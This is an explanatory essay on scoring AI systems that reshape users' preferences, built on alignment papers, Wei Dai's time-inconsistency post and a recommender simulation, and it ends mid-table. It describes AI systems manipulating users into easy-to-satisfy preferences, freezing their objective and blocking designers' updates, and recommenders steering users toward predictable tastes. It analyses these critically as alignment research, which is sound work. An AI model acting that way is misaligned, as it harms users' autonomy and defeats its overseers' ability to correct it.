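# Serving existing users or shaping what people come to want: how to score an AI system that changes preferences

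## How to score a system that changes what its users want

Scoring an AI system means putting a number on what happens when people use it, so that its designers can train it toward a higher number or choose between two versions. For recommender systems, chatbots and personal assistants, the number usually measures how well the system gives people what they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preferentist" for the view behind this practice, which is that an AI system should satisfy one person's preferences, or some aggregate of many people's, as fully as possible. One of the paper's criticisms is that this view treats preferences as static, so it becomes unclear what serving a person would mean once her preferences change.

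An AI system can change its users' preferences. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people do what they like and also come to like what they have been doing. A recommender that learns from users' clicks and then influences what they click can therefore change the preferences its designers meant to measure.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. Which request should the assistant obey? If its designers had trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about health worked better than encouraging good habits, Alice would end up eating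 badly and be truly satisfied. The Alice who made the original request might find this horrifying.

If a system serves only Alice, its designer only has to choose whether to score it by her preferences at deployment, her later preferences, or something independent of both, such as her health. If it has many users, the designer also has to decide whose welfare to count. The total could cover the existing users, who are the people the system serves at deployment, or the resulting population, who are the people there after the system has had its effect, with the preferences they then have. These two decisions are separate, so a designer could count only existing users and still judge their welfare by the preferences they end up with.

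### Three scores

A preference type is a set of preferences that several people can share, and a person's type can change over time. Let $N_0$ be the existing users and $N_X$ the resulting population under system $X$. Person $i$ has type $\theta_i^0$ at deployment and type $\theta_i^X$ afterwards, and $u_\theta(X)$ is how well a person fares under $X$, judged by the preferences of type $\theta$.

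The **existing-user score** is the total welfare of existing users, judged by the preferences they had at deployment:

$$V_{\text{exist}}(X)=\sum_{i\in N_0}u_{\theta_i^0}(X)$$

The **resulting-population score** is the total welfare of the resulting population, judged by the preferences its members then have:

$$V_{\text{result}}(X)=\sum_{i\in N_X}u_{\theta_i^X}(X)$$

The **type score** leaves satisfaction out. It rates how good the resulting types are by some other standard $g$:

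$$V_{\text{type}}(X)=\sum_{i\in N_X}g(\theta_i^X)$$

One candidate for $g$ comes from Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026). *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates a society in which each user's values are a point $V$ in a space, and the social environment has its own best point $E$. A user's direct utility is $\exp(-\beta\lVert V-E\rVert^2)$, which is close to 1 if her values fit her surroundings and close to 0 if they are far from fitting. It doesn't depend on what she would choose. They disclaim any ethical prescription here and note that resisting society can be a moral necessity, but anyone who used their formula to choose between systems would be using a type score.

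The existing-user and resulting-population scores treat $u$ as welfare, which assumes preference-satisfaction theory, the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) explains that the desire only has to come true, whatever the person feels about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well Being* lists two rival families of theories. Hedonist theories hold that pleasure and pain determine well-being, and objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Economists have mostly favored the preference-satisfaction view. Heathwood's *Desire-fulfillment theory* (2015) traces how welfare economists, including John Harsanyi, went from treating preference as a sign of well-being to treating its satisfaction as well-being itself.

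Heathwood distinguishes two versions of the theory. One adds up every satisfied and frustrated desire in a life, and the other goes by which whole life the person most wants to lead. The results can differ, because somebody may prefer a life with less satisfaction in it. This matters a good deal for a system that makes people easier to please, since a person can accept that she would be more satisfied as a different type of person and still not want to become one.

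Carroll and colleagues write down the choice of standard for a single person over time. They start from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical description of an agent acting step by step, and let the person's reward function change along the way. At step $t$ the world is in state $s_t$, the AI takes action $a_t$, and the world moves to $s_{t+1}$. The person's current mental condition, $\theta$, determines what value she puts on that step. The question is which $\theta$ to put into the sum

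$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Of the eight objectives they compare, four answer it directly:

- *Initial reward* uses $\theta_0$, the one she began with, at every step.
- *Final reward* uses the one she ends with.
- *Real-time reward* uses whichever she has at each step.
- *Privileged reward* uses a fixed $\theta^*$ that somebody has decided is the correct one.

Initial reward is the existing-user score for a population of one, and final reward is the nearest match to the resulting-population score. Privileged reward resembles the type score, but a chosen set of preferences is used to evaluate what happens to Alice, whereas a type score evaluates the preferences Alice has. Carroll and colleagues concede that their reward functions cannot explicitly evaluate a move from one reward function to another. The sum therefore cannot directly include meta-preferences, which are preferences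 about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. Franklin and colleagues consider meta-preferences necessary to any ethics of preference change.

Carroll and colleagues think that making $\theta$ part of the state of the world, and writing one reward function that takes it as an input, only moves the problem. The single function must still value each step from somebody's point of view, and on the most natural reading it is the same as real-time reward. (John Broome has a related worry about such moves, that causing a preference does not make something an object of that preference.) Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has settled how to value whole histories, the problem reduces to an ordinary one with a constant reward function, but this reduction does not help anyone decide how to value those histories.

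It is also hard to say when a preference has changed. Someone who turns down breakfast because she has just eaten probably wants the same things as before, and so does someone who switches products after learning a fact. Carroll and colleagues doubt that these cases should count as changes in a person's reward function, but they expect methods that learn from human feedback to confuse them with real changes of taste. The scoring problem remains even if we assume that the changes are genuine and everyone can see them.

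### One hundred users

There are 100 users, 70 of type H and 30 of type E, and two systems to choose from. System S gives every user 6 and changes nobody's type. System T gives H users 4 and E users 9, and turns 50 of the H users into E users. Nobody joins or leaves.

S scores higher by preferences at deployment (600 to 550), but T scores higher by later preferences (800 to 600). T's two scores differ only because the existing-user score counts each of the 50 converts at 4, while the resulting-population score counts each at 9.

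Now subtract 5 from every E utility, so that an E user gets 1 from S and 4 from T.

| | System S | System T | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing-user score | 70×6 + 30×6 = 600 | 70×4 + 30×9 = 550 | S by 50 |
| Resulting-population score | 70×6 + 30×6 = 600 | 20×4 + 80×9 = 800 | T by 200 |
| Existing-user score, E lowered by 5 | 70×6 + 30×1 = 450 | 70×4 + 30×4 = 400 | S by 50 |
| Resulting-population score, E lowered by 5 | 70×6 + 30×1 = 450 | 20×4 + 80×4 = 400 | S by 50 |

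The subtraction does not change E's preferences. An E user still prefers T to S by 3 points. She would make the same choices as before, including choices between gambles, so we could not use click logs or a survey of her choices to tell which set of numbers is right. But S now has the higher resulting-population score instead of T.

Adding any constant $k$ to E's utilities shows why. There are 30 existing E users under either system, so both existing-user totals change by $30k$ and the gap between them stays at 50. The resulting population has 30 E users under S and 80 under T, so T's lead there is $200+50k$, which falls to zero at $k=-4$. When types change, the score therefore depends on whether a person at 9 on E's scale is better off than a person at 6 on H's scale, which preferences alone do not determine.

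The existing-user score still depends on assumptions. Doubling E's utilities instead also leaves E's preferences unchanged, but T then wins by preferences at deployment, 820 to 780. The existing-user score does not need a common zero, but like any total over people of different types, it needs an exchange rate between one person's gain and another's.

The designers can use later preferences without comparing levels if they hold those preferences fixed across both systems. They would score both S and T by E's preferences for the 80 people who would be E under T, and score the other 20 as H. T then wins by 200, and adding a constant to E's utilities doesn't change the result. But this only gives the designers a second verdict, which contradicts the one from preferences at deployment. Carroll and colleagues call a case "normatively ambiguous" when no way of running the system is best by every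 reward function the person could come to have, and the same problem arises here with 100 people.

These adjustments don't affect the type score, which uses $g$ rather than $u$. If H is rated 1 and E is rated 0, S wins 70 to 20. If the ratings are swapped, T wins 80 to 30.

### Three routes to the same total

The resulting-population score depends on how many people of each type there are and how each type fares. It would also be 800 if 50 H users had closed their accounts and 50 E users had signed up, or if 50 H users had died and 50 people of type E had been born, even though these are very different events.

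In **within-person change**, the same person comes to have different preferences. The simulation by Tomašev and colleagues models this kind of change, keeping the same users throughout. At every step, each user's values shift a little at random and move toward her neighbours' values, the values that suit her environment, and her AI assistant's model of what she used to value.

In a **change of composition**, the share of each type changes because different people are present, even if nobody has changed her mind. This can happen when people join or leave a product. Suppose a video service drops its documentaries, and the people who loved them go elsewhere. With the numbers from the example, average satisfaction among active users rises from 6 to 8, but only the 30 E users who were there all along are certain to have gained. A new user had a life and preferences before she signed up, and if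 a rival service was already giving her 8, then her 9 is a gain of 1. A score that is supposed to track welfare also has to include how people fare after they leave, which a company's own usage data typically doesn't show.

The remaining route is the replacement of people over generations. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a population with two preference types. Selfish people care about their own material payoff. Conditional cooperators are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to do so. Pairs of strangers play a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by defecting. Each player may act through a "moral AI" that can only cooperate, and the other player can see whether they are using one. In the paper's illustrative numbers, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each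 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. When both sides cooperate, conditional cooperators also get 3 extra units of utility, though no extra material payoff.

Consider a population in which 40 of every 100 people are conditional cooperators. Without AI, they are too few to trust strangers, so everybody defects and gets 1. When the moral AI is available, 70% of the conditional cooperators adopt it, according to Ao and Wu's formulas. The average conditional cooperator then gets 2.4 by her own preferences, and the average selfish person gets 2.12. Both types are better off by their own preferences, so the existing-user score rises without anyone having to compare the types.

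Selection in the model runs on material payoff, though, and cooperators average about 1.31 against 2.12 for the other type. Their share therefore shrinks towards one in six, at which point nobody uses the moral AI, everybody defects, and everybody's payoff is back to 1. The resulting-population score ends where it would have been with no AI, while a type score that favours cooperators has dropped from 40 to about 17. Ao and Wu state explicitly that this is an evolutionary effect and that no individual's moral preferences erode. Their mathematics requires only that the type with the higher material payoff becomes more common, but if children take after their parents, the later population is made up of different people.

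Population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different people or different numbers of people exist, applies literally here. On the person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, so adding happy people is not in itself an improvement. If a person of type E will be born only if the designers choose T, her 9 does not count in T's favour on this view, because there is nobody for whom T is better than the alternative. Those who reject the view have to say how well a life must go before adding it improves the world, a threshold Broome calls the neutral level. This question does not arise for people who join or leave a product, because they exist either way.

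Within-person change is an intermediate case, and population ethics applies to it by analogy. One can treat Alice before and Alice after as two selves and ask whether creating a satisfied later self is good. Carroll and colleagues observe that summing the rewards of successive selves assumes that welfare adds up over time and that different selves' evaluations are comparable, and philosophers contest both assumptions. The analogy is limited because the 50 converts in the example are alive under both S and T, so even someone who holds the person-affecting view can ask whether the change was good for them. To answer, she has to know whether a person is better off as an E at 9 than as an H at 6, and she can't determine that from the preferences of H and E.

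## Scoring by the preferences existing users already have

To compute the existing-user score, the designers judge every version of the system by what each person wanted on the day of deployment, whatever she comes to want later. They therefore don't have to decide whether a person is better off as an E at 9 than as an H at 6.

### The case for existing users

Tomašev and colleagues note that researchers often frame alignment as a principal-agent problem, in which an agent acts on behalf of a principal. For a deployed product, the obvious principals are its existing users. Suppose a woman hires an estate agent to find her a house with a garden. He talks her out of wanting a garden and then finds her a flat that she loves. She may be very happy with him, but he didn't do what she hired him to do. If houses with gardens were scarce that month, he also had an obvious motive for changing her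 mind.

The system also did not influence the preferences its users arrived with, so designers can use those preferences as an independent check on it. If they judge a system by preferences it helped create, a high score could come from good service or from successful influence. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues more generally that satisfying expressed preferences cannot distinguish systems that respect people's agency from systems that get compliance by shaping what people want.

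The existing-user score does not reward an AI for manipulating people into being easier to please, because the later type $\theta_i^X$ does not appear in the formula. In 2007 a poster called DanielLC asked on a utilitarian forum whether it wouldn't be much easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe to suit them. *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem* (Wei Dai, 2010) took up the question for a superintelligent AI.

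The existing-user score gives no reward for making users easy to satisfy, but it can reward keeping their preferences as they were. Alice, for example, asked her assistant to keep her off unhealthy food, but she can always order a burger herself. By the preferences she had at deployment, things go better if she never starts wanting one, so the assistant could score higher by manipulating her to prevent that.

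Another argument is practical, since we can only guess at the preferences of people who don't exist yet, as Nanani pointed out in a comment on Wei Dai's post. The same is true of the preferences that existing people will have in ten years.

### Models that fix the shares of user types

Much formal work on alignment uses this score without presenting it as a choice. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an algorithm that cuts a long menu down to a few items, as a film recommender or a route planner does. A person then picks from the short menu, and she sometimes makes mistakes about what she prefers. People come in $n$ types, and a person is of type $i$ with probability $p_i$. Let $x_C^i$ be what a person of type $i$ picks with the algorithm's help and $x_H^i$ what she picks alone. Social welfare is

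$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i\,\mathbb{E}[u_i(x_C^i)],$$

and the algorithm achieves "uplift" if every type does better with it than without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[u_i(x_C^i)]>\mathbb{E}[u_i(x_H^i)]\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The first formula, multiplied by the number of users, gives the existing-user score. It also gives the resulting-population score, because the shares and utilities don't change in this model, so the mathematics is no reason to prefer either score. But a designer who wants to use the formula needs values for the $p_i$, and before deployment she can measure only the shares among existing users. If the system then changes the shares and she keeps her original values, she has chosen the existing-user score, perhaps without noticing.

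Uplift has an advantage over the welfare sum because it compares each type only with itself, so it doesn't need a common scale for comparing welfare across types. Song and colleagues give the welfare sum the scale it needs by assuming that a favourite item is worth the same to everyone, as is a second favourite, and so on, though they concede that some people are pickier than others.

Maximising welfare can conflict with achieving uplift. Song and colleagues consider a population in which 99% of people are of one type and 1% are of another, with completely different preferences. The algorithm that maximises welfare serves the majority and hurts the minority, so it fails to achieve uplift. Suppose, going beyond their model, that the 1%, who never see anything they like, gradually take on the majority's tastes. If the designer measures the population again, she finds only one type, and the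 same algorithm now achieves uplift as long as it helps the majority. Uplift protects the minority only if she keeps testing for the original types. Song and colleagues suggest several extensions, including repeated interactions and algorithms that have to learn what people prefer, but none in which the algorithm changes what people prefer.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work with a list of $N$ individuals instead of types. Writing $m$ for the model that a company deploys, their welfare sum is

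$$U(m)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}w_n\,U_n(m),$$

where $w_n$ is the weight on person $n$ and $U_n(m)$ is how much better she does under the model than if it chose at random between two options. Here the assumption of fixed preferences does mathematical work. The paper represents each person's preferences as a vector $\theta_n$ and sums up everything the model does to people in a second vector, its "impact" $\psi$. Her welfare is then the inner product $\theta_n^{\top}\psi$. Because $\theta_n$ is a constant, welfare is linear in $\psi$, and finding the best model becomes a linear optimisation problem over a convex set. If using the model changed $\theta_n$, both factors would depend on the model and in general the linearity would disappear.

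The linear form makes it easy to add protections, such as a floor on each individual's welfare. Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot responses. Some annotators did worse than under random choice when the model maximised total welfare. The same happened under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method, in which a company trains a model on people's comparisons between its answers. Floors kept everyone above the chosen level but lowered average welfare, and lowered it more as the floor rose towards zero.

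They also point out that RLHF already weights people implicitly, through who gets into the pool of annotators. A score that appears to reflect existing users' preferences may therefore reflect those of the people the company paid to compare answers, who may want quite different things.

### Dai's time-inconsistency problem

Suppose the designers do have the right list of people. Wei Dai's post shows what goes wrong when the list changes. His target is preference utilitarianism, the view that we ought to satisfy preferences as fully as possible, summed over everyone. Let $h$ be a whole history of the world and $u_i(h)$ how good it is by person $i$'s preferences. He begins with an AI whose objective adds up the preferences of everyone who exists at any time in the history:

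$$U(h)=\sum_{i\in P(h)}u_i(h).$$

DanielLC worries that this AI might kill everybody and create people who are easier to satisfy, or persuade existing people to be content with the world as it is.

The natural repair is to count only the people who exist at time $t$, when the AI makes its decision:

$$U'_t(h)=\sum_{i\in P_t}u_i(h).$$

Killing people to replace them no longer pays, because the victims' preferences are the ones that count. But people are born and die, so $P_t$ changes, and the AI in ten years' time will be pursuing a different objective from the one it has today. If it can foresee this and rewrite its own objective, then by today's objective it does better to freeze today's list at $T_0$, the moment of the rewrite:

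$$U''(h)=\sum_{i\in P_{T_0}}u_i(h).$$

Suppose an AI system serves 100 people. Over the next ten years, 30 of them die and 30 newcomers replace them. In year 10, the system must choose between two policies, A and B. Each person's score is 1 if the system chooses the policy she prefers and 0 otherwise.

| | Prefer A | Prefer B |
|---|---|---|
| Roster in year 0 | 55 | 45 |
| Die before year 10 | 25 | 5 |
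| Arrive before year 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Roster in year 10 | 30 | 70 |

The system can predict all this in year 0. If it leaves its objective alone, it will choose B in year 10, which is worth 45 by the preferences of the year-0 roster. If it freezes the roster now, it will choose A, which is worth 55, so it freezes the roster. In year 10, it imposes A on behalf of 55 people, 25 of whom have died, on a population in which 70 out of 100 want B.

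Nobody in this example changed her mind, but the arithmetic would be the same if the 30 had lived and all come to prefer B. The designers can't avoid the problem by fixing the roster themselves at the outset, because the system would still choose A. Either the system keeps serving a roster some of whose members are gone, or the designers update the roster and the system does better, by its current objective, if it prevents the update.

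How much this matters depends on the system. A video recommender cannot edit its own objective, and engineers who retrain it every week can give it new data, so the only danger for them is that the data goes stale. But the incentive also applies to whoever controls the roster. For example, a founding board that cares only about a club's present members may serve them best by making the rules impossible to amend.

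Mitchell Porter objected in the comments that an AI would have to be badly programmed to make the switch. On his reading, $U'$ depends on time and $U''$ does not, so they are different functions, and an AI that really had the first would see no gain in adopting the second. This reading restores consistency if the objective scores each year by the preferences of the people alive in that year. In the example, B would then count for 70 in year 10, and freezing would gain nothing. But this also brings back DanielLC's problem, because a system with that objective does better if the people alive in year 10 are easy to satisfy, and it has ten years to influence who they are and what they want.

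Stuart Armstrong proposed what he called a simple hack. The AI should count how a decision affects people's expected utility under their current preferences, ignore how it affects the preferences themselves, and treat deaths as very bad. JustinShovelain asked what would keep such an AI from immediately rewriting itself to care only about people's current preferences, since that change does very well by those preferences. Armstrong conceded elsewhere in the thread that the hack did not work as he had hoped. Dai links to his post in *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize*, a guide to problems that may still need explaining to AI researchers, company leaders and policymakers.

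### Static and dynamic alignment

The phrase "what people want" is ambiguous. Someone who orders the soup of the day on Monday for Thursday's lunch may mean Monday's lentil soup or whatever soup the kitchen is serving on Thursday. Under static alignment, a system pursues what people wanted when its designers trained or deployed it. Under dynamic alignment, it pursues whatever people want at the time, so its target changes when their preferences do.

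The existing-user score is static. Dynamic alignment, which tracks preferences as they change, can be built in two ways, each with a different fault. In the first, $U'_t$, designers have the system serve people's present preferences at every moment, give it no credit for satisfying what they will want later, and update the target as people change. A system that can foresee the updates has a reason to block them. In the second, designers train the system today to satisfy whatever preferences people turn out to have. This system has no reason to resist an update, but it gains by steering people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. For systems like present-day recommenders, regular updates from outside seem better, because these systems have little power to block them.

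### Objections to the snapshot

A snapshot can hold back people who would have learned something. *Constructive Alignment* warns that it may misrepresent their longer-term commitments, and Tomašev and colleagues put numbers on a related effect. In their simulated society an assistant pulls its user towards its own, slightly outdated, model of her values. For a single user whose surroundings change steadily, they derive how far her values trail behind the ones that would suit her best. Counted in time steps, the lag is

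$$\frac{1}{r}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right),$$

where $r$ is how readily she learns from her surroundings, $\alpha$ is how strongly the assistant pulls, and $\lambda$ is how fast it updates its model of her. With the paper's default values ($r=0.05$, $\alpha=\lambda=0.1$) she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 cuts the lag to 24.

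A permanent snapshot means $\lambda=0$. If her surroundings then change once, permanently, she moves a third of the way to the values that would now suit her and stops there, according to the same equations. In one of the paper's simulations, a strongly influenced population stayed badly adapted after a sudden shock and kept using its assistants heavily because the assistants still matched their users.

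These results depend on the assumptions that there is a best set of values for the surroundings and that the assistant can only pull people towards their own past values. The model therefore cannot show the opposite danger, an assistant that updates quickly and leads people towards convenient values.

Defenders of the existing-user score can reply that many people want to learn. Somebody who signs up for a wine course wants her taste to change, so teaching her scores well by the preferences she arrived with. This reply works for changes she can foresee, but less well for what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences. Tomašev and colleagues cite these experiences as a reason against anchoring people to their current values.

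Another reply is that people sometimes change their answers without having learned anything. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The participants came back for three to five sessions over up to two weeks, and the same six pairs of patients kept reappearing in shuffled order. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had begun to consider fewer factors, while others seemed to fluctuate at random. A system that always followed the latest answer could mistake the effects of tiredness for moral growth, but an earlier answer could also have been given when the person was tired. Keswani and colleagues say that whether to follow the earlier answer, the later one or neither depends on why the person changed,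 and that choices alone are a poor guide to the reason.

The claim that the system did not produce its users' preferences is also weaker than it looks, because an earlier version may have produced them. Suppose 70 of a video service's 100 users prefer documentaries, and each yearly release, as a side effect, converts a tenth of the remaining documentary fans to short clips. After four releases, only about 46 users still prefer documentaries, and most prefer clips. If the company scores each release by the preferences users had on the day it came out, no release gains any score from converting people. Yet the fifth release is scored by how well it serves a majority that the first four created.

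The score can remove a system's reward for manipulation even though its users' preferences, like everyone's, have been shaped by outside influence. That is a good defence of the incentive, but it doesn't give the preferences themselves any authority. The company could go back to what people wanted before the first release, but the further back it goes, the more it holds people to wishes they have given up, for good reasons as well as bad ones.

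Finally, the score gives later generations no weight of their own. If the original group of 100 shrank by 30% each decade, only 17 would be left after fifty years, but the score would still count all 100 and nobody else. Someone who holds the person-affecting view might accept this for people whose existence depends on the designers' choice, but the newcomers in the table arrive whichever policy the system picks.

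The commenter wedrifid accepted counting only the preferences of people alive today, because many of them care about those who come after them. They do, but people often want things for their grandchildren that the grandchildren don't want. Dai turned to the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to take everyone into account, including past, future and merely possible people. RobinZ replied that an equal sum over every logically possible set of preferences is zero, since each set has an exact opposite. Hanson proposed to break the tie by creating the creatures that existing creatures would prefer to exist, and then satisfying them, which again leaves the decision to those who already exist.

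## Scoring by satisfaction in the population that results

Designers who use the resulting-population score count the preferences of the people who live with the outcome, as they stand at that time. Suppose a town of 100 people closes its main street to cars. On the day of the vote, 70 residents are against the closure and 30 are for it. Five years later, 50 of the opponents have come to like the quiet, so 80 residents want the street to stay closed. A councillor who went by the preferences on the day of the vote would still have to reopen it.

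Defenders of the score also appeal to impartiality. Preference utilitarians don't give a preference extra weight because of whose it is, and it is hard to see why they should give it extra weight because it came first. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers people who take a high risk of HIV for quick relief. He thinks we have to weigh their wish for relief against their future selves' preference not to live with AIDS.

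But strict impartiality is a reason to count both earlier and later wants, and the resulting-population score leaves out the earlier ones. Tomašev and colleagues cite a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that counts both. He thinks a person whose values change over time should choose by a weighted combination of the values of her past, present and expected future selves.

A defender can answer that the later preferences usually last longer. Tomasik suggests counting the moments at which someone holds a preference. If a resident resents the closure for six months and then enjoys it for ten years, her later view gets about 95% of the weight. The resulting-population score would then approximate this count well for changes that happen fast and last, but poorly for somebody who had already spent forty years wanting the opposite. Tomasik admits that, oddly, his method might make helping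 the old matter more than helping the young if the old have held their preferences for longer.

### Every preference comes from somewhere

Many people feel that satisfying the preferences someone already has helps her, but that creating a preference in order to satisfy it does not. Defenders of Robin Hanson's proposal to take future and merely possible people into account need to answer this objection, and they can do so with a short argument.

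Suppose a woman spends an evening with someone she loves in a room that smells of roses, and she is fond of the smell for the rest of her life. A friend who later brings her roses does her some good. If he did her no good because something had to create the fondness first, nobody could ever help anybody, since something creates every preference. Now suppose someone created the fondness on purpose, and that doing so was neither right nor wrong. Bringing her roses is still good. It shouldn't matter whether one person or two were involved, so a person who creates the fondness and then brings the roses also does some good.

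One could resist this conclusion by holding that creating a preference is bad enough to outweigh the good of satisfying it. But every birth creates preferences, so having children would generally be bad, even if the children turned out happy. Most people would find that harder to believe than the original conclusion.

The argument leaves out a middle position. Creating a preference might be like taking out a loan, and satisfying it like repaying the loan, which only returns the borrower to where she started. Creating a satisfied preference would then be neutral, and so would having a happy child. Christoph Fehige holds a view of this kind, on which we ought to satisfy those who have preferences but needn't create satisfied ones. The first half of the argument still counts against giving created preferences no weight. Once the residents like their quiet street, reopening it is a loss to them,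 whoever got them to like it. But a designer can accept this and still refuse to give a system credit for creating the preference.

### Economists on changing tastes

Harsanyi's *Welfare economics of variable tastes* (1953) addressed the same problem in economics. Harsanyi later argued for a common ranking of lives, including lives led with different tastes, and Broome's *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* (1993) reconstructs his argument. In this argument, people have preferences about what kind of person to be as well as about their circumstances, and anyone exposed to exactly the same causes would have the same preferences. A single function, with those causes as one of its inputs, therefore describes everyone's preferences. If that function gave a common ranking of lives, the designers with 100 users could use it to determine whether it is better to live as an E at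 9 or as an H at 6.

Broome replies that the function contains many rankings, one for each set of causes. He would rather live as an academic, even in the conditions of British academics at the time, than as a financial adviser in a financial adviser's conditions. He expects a financial adviser to prefer the opposite. Even a complete explanation of how they each came to their preference would not give them a shared ranking.

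Broome finds a related mistake in a model of addiction by the economist Menahem Yaari, who avoided it in a later paper. Suppose that drinking whisky today makes a person value whisky more tomorrow. In Broome's simplified version, her utility tomorrow is

$$U=w_1w_2+b_2,$$

where $w_1$ is the whisky she drinks today, and $w_2$ and $b_2$ are the whisky and bread she has tomorrow. Say she will have 2 units of whisky and 10 of bread. If she raises today's drinking from 1 unit to 4, tomorrow's utility goes up from 12 to 18, and the extra whisky appears to have done her good. But we can divide the formula by $w_1$ and get $w_2+b_2/w_1$, which describes exactly the same choices tomorrow. By this formula, her utility falls from 12 to 4.5. Anyone who scores a system by later satisfaction has to choose between such formulas, just as the designers with 100 users had to choose a scale for E.

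The German economist von Weizsäcker (2005), in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*, agrees that utilities under different tastes are not comparable, and he tries to do without the comparison. In his model, a consumer's tastes $q$ depend on what she has consumed in the past, and a basket of goods $x$ gives her utility $U(x;q)$. Over time, this number changes at the rate

$$\dot U=\sum_i\frac{\partial U}{\partial x_i}\dot x_i+\sum_i\frac{\partial U}{\partial q_i}\dot q_i.$$

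The first sum comes from changes in what she has, valued by her tastes at that moment, and the second comes from changes in the tastes themselves. Von Weizsäcker keeps only the first, because he thinks comparisons across tastes have no economic meaning. He counts a consumer's situation as improving if, by her current tastes, her present basket is at least as good as the one she had a moment ago.

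He then calls basket B better than basket A if a consumer who is used to A can get to B by a path of such improvements. This definition fails if such a path can lead back to A, because A would then be better than itself. Von Weizsäcker shows that, under some further conditions, this cannot happen if tastes are adaptive. Tastes are adaptive when people value what they have, relative to the alternatives, more highly than they would if they were used to something else. Someone who tires of whatever she has could improve at every step and still end up where she started. Von Weizsäcker (2014), in *Adaptive Preferences and Institutional Stability*, gives a stronger result, that improvements never lead back to the starting point if and only if preferences are adaptive.

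The social theorist Jon Elster thought adaptation was a reason to distrust satisfaction. He called it "sour grapes", after the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach must be sour. If people stop wanting what they can't get, their satisfaction is weak evidence that they are well served. Von Weizsäcker's theorem requires people to have this same tendency.

Von Weizsäcker's method gives some protection against sour grapes. If a video service drops its documentaries, the method counts a loss at that moment, because viewers still want documentaries. When they later stop missing them, only their tastes change, so the method adds nothing to offset the loss. The resulting-population score would count their later contentment in full.

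The protection is weaker against a system that can influence tastes directly. In the basic model, only a person's own consumption changes what she likes. If an assistant could also change her tastes, it could persuade her to prefer tea to coffee, swap her coffee for tea, then persuade her to prefer coffee again and swap back. Each swap would count as an improvement, even though she would end up with the coffee she started with.

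### Two ways to satisfy a preference

The main objection to the resulting-population score is that it rewards making people easy to please. If Ann wants an apple and has a banana, you can give her an apple or get her to want the banana. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that preference utilitarianism is neutral between these, because on that view only the resulting amount of satisfaction matters.

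Sometimes changing a preference seems right. Zinke imagines a teenage daughter who longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport. In another of Zinke's cases, a couple can afford only one honeymoon, and one wants the sea while the other wants the mountains. No trip will satisfy both unless somebody's preference changes. These cases are a problem for anyone who thinks that only the preferences people already have should count.

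Zinke then describes a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, she will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would maximize preference satisfaction without changing anything else in the world, so a preference utilitarian seems obliged to do it.

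Most people strongly prefer that nobody rewire them, but Zinke argues that the machine can remove this meta-preference first and then change the rest without going against anything the person wants. This argument works only if a preference stops counting once it is gone. Someone who counted each preference for as long as the person held it would include the initial violation, although the satisfaction that followed could easily outweigh it.

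Zinke considers a rule that would give the intuitive answers: satisfy the preferences people actually have, and change them only if that is impossible. It lets the parents steer their daughter away from singing and keeps most of us out of the machine. But she objects that preference utilitarians have no grounds for adopting it. The natural grounds are the value of autonomy or of forming one's own preferences, and preference utilitarians can't appeal to either because they hold that satisfaction is the only good.

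Whether a company improves its programmes or shifts its viewers' tastes may depend on cost. If raising a viewer's satisfaction by one point costs \$10 through better programmes and \$1 through shifting her tastes towards programmes the company already has, a system trained on later satisfaction will shift her tastes.

### The 2022 recommender study

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this incentive in a simulation. At the time, more and more recommender engineers were using reinforcement learning to maximise long-term engagement instead of immediate clicks.

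Each simulated user's preference is a direction on a circle, and so is each item of content. Her engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 if the item exactly matches her taste and −1 if it is the opposite. At every step, the recommender shows her a mix of content and she picks an item, with some randomness. She then expects future feeds to resemble the one she has just seen, and she leans towards preferences that would make such feeds more engaging, though she gives nine times as much weight to what she already likes.

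The users started out clustered around 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users choose less randomly around 80 degrees on the circle, and much less randomly around 270 degrees. A recommender can get more engagement from people who choose predictably, so the users at 270 degrees were the easiest to please.

With a recommender that showed content at random, users mostly drifted towards 80 degrees. The long-horizon recommender drove them to around 270 degrees. A "myopic" recommender, trained only for immediate engagement, pushed them the same way as the long-horizon one, but much less strongly. The table gives the total value of what users chose, judged by three sets of preferences.

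| Recommender | Preferences held at each step | Initial preferences | Preferences they would have had with random content |
|---|---|---|---|
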